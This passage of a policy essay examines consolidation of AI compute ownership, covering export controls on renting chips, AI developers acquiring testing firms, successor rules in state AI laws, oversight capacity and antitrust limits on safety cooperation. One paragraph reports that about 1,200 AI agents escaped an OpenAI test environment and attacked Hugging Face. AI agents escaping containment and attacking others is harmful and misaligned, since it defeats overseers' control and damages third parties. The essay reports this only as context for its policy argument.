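The US has been slower to regulate who may rent chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who come through resellers, and report when one of them trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. More than a year later the department had not adopted the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, but the January 2021 order behind the identity checks remained.

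American export controls cover shipping chips abroad more directly than renting them out. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer from a country such as China will use rented chips to train models for military or weapons purposes. Much ordinary renting remains uncontrolled. Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department control remote use as it controls exports.

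Export law handles a change of owner better than the AI laws do. A company cannot transfer its export licence to another without the US Commerce Department's written approval. A company that buys another's assets may also be liable for the seller's past export violations. In 2002 the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich paid $1.76 million to settle a case over illegal exports by a business whose assets it had bought, after a judge ruled that it could be held liable for them.

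A neocloud roll-up should worry about the customers it acquires, because nobody may ever have checked some of them. Epoch AI suspects that smaller Asian cloud companies have helped smuggle chips into China. A careful buyer would check its new customers' identities before merging the firms' customer lists, because afterwards it is harder to trace which firm accepted which customer.

### When a developer buys the testers

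AI developers use outside software to record their training runs and to look for weaknesses in their models. The records are commercially sensitive because they can show which settings a developer tried, how quickly a model improved and when a run failed. A rival could save months by learning which experiments to skip.

In 2025, CoreWeave acquired Weights & Biases, which makes one of the most widely used of these tracking tools. OpenAI has used it. Customers of other cloud companies use it too, so CoreWeave now owns a firm that may hold records of work done on its competitors' machines. CoreWeave said customers could keep using the software with any cloud. That protects their choice of supplier, but contracts and internal access rules determine whether CoreWeave's sales staff can see how much a competitor's customer is training.

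OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would buy Neptune, a competitor of Weights & Biases. Neptune said it would wind down its service for other customers over the following months. OpenAI therefore does not keep receiving its rivals' records, but those rivals lost a supplier and had to move years of data elsewhere. If more developers acquire their tool suppliers and close them to other customers, each remaining supplier will hold records from a larger share of the industry.

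In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications by simulating attacks on them. Promptfoo's core program is open-source, and OpenAI said it would keep developing it. A company that runs the program on its own computers doesn't have to show OpenAI the results, and anyone can read the code or maintain an independent copy. But OpenAI now decides which attacks the official version tries first and how it scores the answers, including answers from other companies' models.

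Owners and customers now compete as a result of these purchases, but the purchases alone don't show that a buyer has looked at a rival's data or softened a test. All three firms also sold software that customers ran themselves. Taking over a firm that judges models itself, as an auditor judges a company's accounts, would damage independence more.

The state laws would not prevent common ownership of a developer and its evaluator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to state, in their report on a new model, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but neither law defines "third party" or requires evaluators to be independent. An evaluator wholly owned by the developer could hardly count as a third party, but one that was 30% owned by the developer, or that belonged to one of the developer's main investors, might.

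Under both laws, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation also does not count as deployment. This is sensible, because it lets testers examine a model before the developer has published its report. It also means that when an AI developer buys a testing company, the tester may already have access to a competitor's unreleased model.

### Binding the next owner

New York could restore the successor clause, but the old wording would miss many deals. The clause applied only if the seller gave up every right in the model, so the duties would not have passed to the buyer if the seller kept a small licence. It would also have missed hire-and-license deals, in which the original firm usually keeps its technology. A better rule might bind whoever controls the weights and offers the model commercially.

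Such a rule would need an exception for models whose weights are free to download. Otherwise, a small firm that hosted one could owe the same reports as the company that trained it. The rule could also make a failing developer harder to sell, since a buyer that wanted an old model for a narrow purpose would have to pay for a full safety programme. Limiting the successor's duties to reporting incidents and maintaining existing safeguards would lower that cost.

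California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its instructions are to follow technological change and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. They do not mention changes of ownership, but the department could treat a sold model as a case that the present wording does not cover.

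A successor clause would not have preserved xAI's numerical limits, because xAI was bound throughout. Preserving them would take a rule that keeps the old framework in force for a period after a takeover, say a year, unless the new version is at least as strict. Regulators would then have to decide which framework is stricter. That could be hard, since xAI's new version has weaker numerical limits but covers more risks, as the table above shows. Regulators could avoid most of this difficulty by freezing only the measurable limits.

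Advance notice would help regulators ask about such changes before the staff who know the systems leave. New York's office can already require additional reports. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which must approve anyone seeking control of an insurer based in the state, so the department knows how to question a buyer about money, management and plans before a sale. But a developer about to run out of cash may not have time to wait for approval. A short notice period, with a named person responsible for safety after the sale, would be less of a burden and would also suit hire-and-license deals. Regulators can look past a deal's legal form, as the UK's competition authority did in 2024 when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger.

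For testing and monitoring firms, the usual remedy is a firewall, which keeps the acquired firm's customer data away from the buyer's other staff. The conditions FTC staff negotiated for IonQ's purchase of SkyWater included one but never took effect. A firewall is hard to check from outside, because a conversation between two employees leaves no record. An owner can also gradually weaken a firewall by moving staff across it.

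Customers can protect themselves better by keeping control of their data. A developer that runs tracking and testing software on its own machines, and holds the encryption keys for whatever it stores elsewhere, has little to lose if a rival buys the supplier. Smaller developers may not have the engineers to do this. They could instead ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of a sale, let them leave with their data, and delete its copies before the new owner takes over.

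## Do fewer owners make AI easier or harder to oversee?

A regulator would need far fewer people to inspect ten large owners of AI compute than two hundred small ones, but it would still need inspectors and the power to act on what they find. No US federal agency has that job today. Large owners also gain influence over governments, and over customers with few alternatives, whether or not anyone inspects them.

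### The case for a few large owners

The idea of overseeing AI through its hardware took its present form in 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. The paper compares compute with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms easily, but a large group of chips needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. The owner can deny people access to the chips and measure how much each user uses them. Only a few companies can make the chips. A government could therefore use compute to find out who is training powerful models, steer capacity towards uses it favours, and stop people who break the rules.

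*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that companies that rent out chips protect the systems they host, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. A provider could do much of the checking without reading customers' data, because it already knows how much compute each customer uses and can often tell a large training run from inference.

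Neither paper recommends that cloud companies merge. Sastry and colleagues relied on concentration in chip manufacturing, and they discussed a chip registry that would let a government track chips to small owners too. They also listed the centralisation of power as one danger of governing AI through compute.

Another argument for fewer owners is that overseeing them would take fewer inspectors. If an inspectorate assigned six people to each company, it would need 1,200 for two hundred neoclouds and 60 for ten large companies. The saving applies only to work done once per company, such as testing how it checks new customers or who can log in to its machines. Inspectors would have as many data centres to visit after a merger as before. Large owners can also afford better security, although buyers have often been slow to extend it to the firms they acquire.

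Few people can do the work of overseeing AI, so the number of companies matters more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI developer give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other developers.

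Bank supervision has a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had access to the bank and found many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made it fix its problems quickly enough.

AI has fewer supervisors, with weaker powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". In December the Department of Justice wrote that it would not be a "general regulator"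 of AI (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026). Until some agency has inspectors, having fewer companies to inspect will not make oversight easier.

### How much would more mergers add?

A regulator could already reach most of the world's AI compute because so few companies own it. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, all American, held about 78% of it at the end of 2025. Merging the neoclouds would make only part of the rest easier to inspect.

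Within that remainder, a small provider that never checks its customers could host a training run large enough to fall under California's law. At the speed implied by Meta's published figures, the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B would pass the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. Those chips amount to less than 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

A customer might also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. A single owner of those providers could see the total, but only after combining their customer records, which companies that make many acquisitions tend to postpone. A government could get the same information without any mergers by making every provider report its largest customers to one office. The Commerce Department proposed something similar for foreign customers in January 2024 but abandoned the plan.

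### Bargaining with a government

Some people who run AI companies are also concerned about the companies' power. In January 2026 Amodei described AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, partly because they control large data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A government that depends on a company may hesitate to punish it. For example, Eric Holder, then US attorney general, told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. He later said that no bank was beyond prosecution.

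The same problem could arise with compute. If a regulator suspends an owner with 2% of a country's capacity, the other providers can absorb most of its customers. If it suspends an owner with half, the others would have to double their capacity to replace it. Officials can work out which hospitals and ministries would lose service, so the owner does not need to make a threat. A buyer is unlikely to reach such a share worldwide, but in a small country it might need less than 120 megawatts to do so.

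Governments also have leverage, because a company cannot move a finished data centre and may have waited years for its power connection. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres and how Ohio introduced special tariffs so that large users bear more of the cost and risk of expanding the grid. Authorities in both places changed the terms for these companies, even though the companies are large enough to affect a region's electricity planning.

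The owner's bargaining position is stronger before it builds, when it can still take the project to another country. At the growth rates of 2026, an owner would have to more than double its capacity every year to keep its share, so it would nearly always have a new site to offer or withhold.

### When the owner has its own AI

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, argues for neutrality rules partly by citing the coding start-up Windsurf, whose software used Anthropic's Claude by default. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute.

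The refusal did less harm because Windsurf could still get some access to Claude through other companies that ran it. Access improved again after a different company, Cognition, bought Windsurf. In this case a model developer refused a customer, but a cloud company that also develops AI would have a similar motive to refuse a rival or serve it last. Moving a large training run to another cloud also takes longer than switching to another model.

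So far, SpaceX has diverted chips from its own model, Grok, to earn more by renting them to Anthropic. An owner with its own AI developer will often prefer the income from renting chips to a rival, at least while its own developer is behind.

Conflicts of interest are most dangerous when compute is scarce. When customers are queuing for capacity, as they were at CoreWeave in late 2026, an owner that turns one away loses almost nothing, while that customer may wait months for chips elsewhere. In a glut, the owner would be left with idle chips and the customer could go to a competitor.

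A private-equity fund that owns only neoclouds has no AI developer to favour. It might raise prices, but it has little reason to care which customer builds the best models. This advantage lasts only until the fund sells them, and an AI developer could be the highest bidder.

Marciniak argues that researchers without much compute cannot reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models, and that free cloud credits may steer them towards topics that suit the provider. Outside researchers also have less to offer a provider than Anthropic does, so a provider would lose little revenue by refusing a university team that wanted to test its owner's model. If there are many independent providers, the team can ask another.

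A strict neutrality rule would conflict with the role Heim and colleagues gave providers, because a company cannot both serve everyone equally and cut off dangerous customers at its own discretion. Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is essential, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can appeal them. A merger mainly makes the provider harder to replace. A regulator could still require the merged company to explain each refusal and let an outside body review it, which would allow refusals on safety grounds and expose those that merely hurt a rival.

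### Faults that spread

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. According to Amazon's published account, the fault began with automated programs that update the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program, running behind, replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. Other Amazon services that relied on DynamoDB failed too. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for much of the day.

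The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries. Four weeks later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT and Claude on the same day, although competing companies run them. Marciniak points out that a customer may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same infrastructure.

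Neither failure resulted from a merger, and buying a company does not by itself connect its systems to the buyer's. Suppose two neoclouds each fail on one random day a year, and a customer of the first keeps a backup at the second. If the two run separate systems, both will be down on the same day about once in 365 years. If a new owner moves them onto the same software and every fault stops both, the customer will lose both its service and its backup once a year.

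When an owner integrates its sites, a single login system and one set of customer records are easier for overseers to inspect, but a mistake in either can affect every site. The owner can reduce this risk by updating one region at a time and keeping each able to run independently, but this gives up some of the savings that justified the purchase.

### Cooperation without a merger

Small owners could also follow common safety rules while staying independent, most simply under a law that binds all of them. They could instead agree on rules among themselves, but US law is stricter about agreements between competitors than about decisions inside one company. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this rule does not cover agreements between a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary.

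If ten neoclouds agreed to reject every customer that had not passed a certain safety test, a rejected customer could sue them for an illegal boycott. A single owner of all ten could quickly adopt the same policy without such an agreement. Strict limits on cooperation could therefore give companies that want common rules another reason to merge, though no known deal had that motive.

The best-known dispute about these limits concerns AI developers. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his September essay, Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow AI progress and proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to its pace. He also asked the government for a limited antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss some safety matters.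 The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported a slowdown.

President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

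The scope of the requested antitrust exemption was unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

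### What existing law allows

Much safety cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Their statement covers warnings about a weakness or an attacker's methods, but not information about prices or output. Jonathan Kanter, who led the department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work requires no exemption.

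Companies already cooperate on this basis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three had been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver to do so.

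Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly, however, may be restricting output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that if a court saw the agreement as a simple restriction, a safety motive would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

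The deal would be more likely to succeed if developers did safety research together and each set its own timetable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests several kinds of joint work, including sharing compute so that smaller developers can test thoroughly. Felstead also argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from legal cooperation.

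That worry has some support. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Companies can ask the agencies whether a specific plan is legal, but Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the answer often takes months. An agency's approval would not stop a private lawsuit.

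Companies had not exhausted these routes, however. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, offered in September to meet any leading AI developer and said that none had asked. His department was considering an update to the 2014 statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber, which represents businesses, did not name the experts.

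Guidance would suit neoclouds well because the most useful way for them to cooperate would be to warn each other about stolen logins and customers who hide their identity, which closely resembles the sharing that the 2014 statement allows. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI safety, is currently a poor place to share these warnings because it has no start-ups or smaller companies as members.

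Cooperation also carries a risk of capture. If a few large companies write a safety test that every provider must pass, they can make it expensive enough to keep small providers out, and they may fail to enforce it on themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

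### Evidence that would separate the arguments

Researchers could test whether conflicts of interest matter by comparing neoclouds bought by AI developers with those bought by funds that own no developer, using unsold neoclouds as a control. If the new owner's rivals waited longer or paid more only at neoclouds bought by developers, the conflict of interest would be the likely cause. If customers fared worse after both kinds of purchase, the owner's greater size would be a better explanation.

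Testing the claim about inspection requires a regulator that inspects. Europe may provide data sooner than the US, because its cybersecurity rules require most medium-sized and large cloud companies to report significant incidents. Counting incidents would mislead, since an owner with better monitoring reports more. It would be more useful to know whether the company or an outsider discovered each incident, and how long the repair took.

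If regulators in one country took longer to act against a dominant owner than against a small one for the same violation, or settled for a smaller fine relative to revenue, that would support the fear that large companies' bargaining power protects them. Large owners also have better lawyers, so the comparison would work best for violations that are hard to dispute, such as a missed reporting deadline.

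Providers hold the most useful evidence about refused customers but seldom publish it. They could release yearly counts of refusals, giving the reasons but not the customers' names. Regulators would need those figures from before and after a provider is bought, so collection should start while most neoclouds are still independent.
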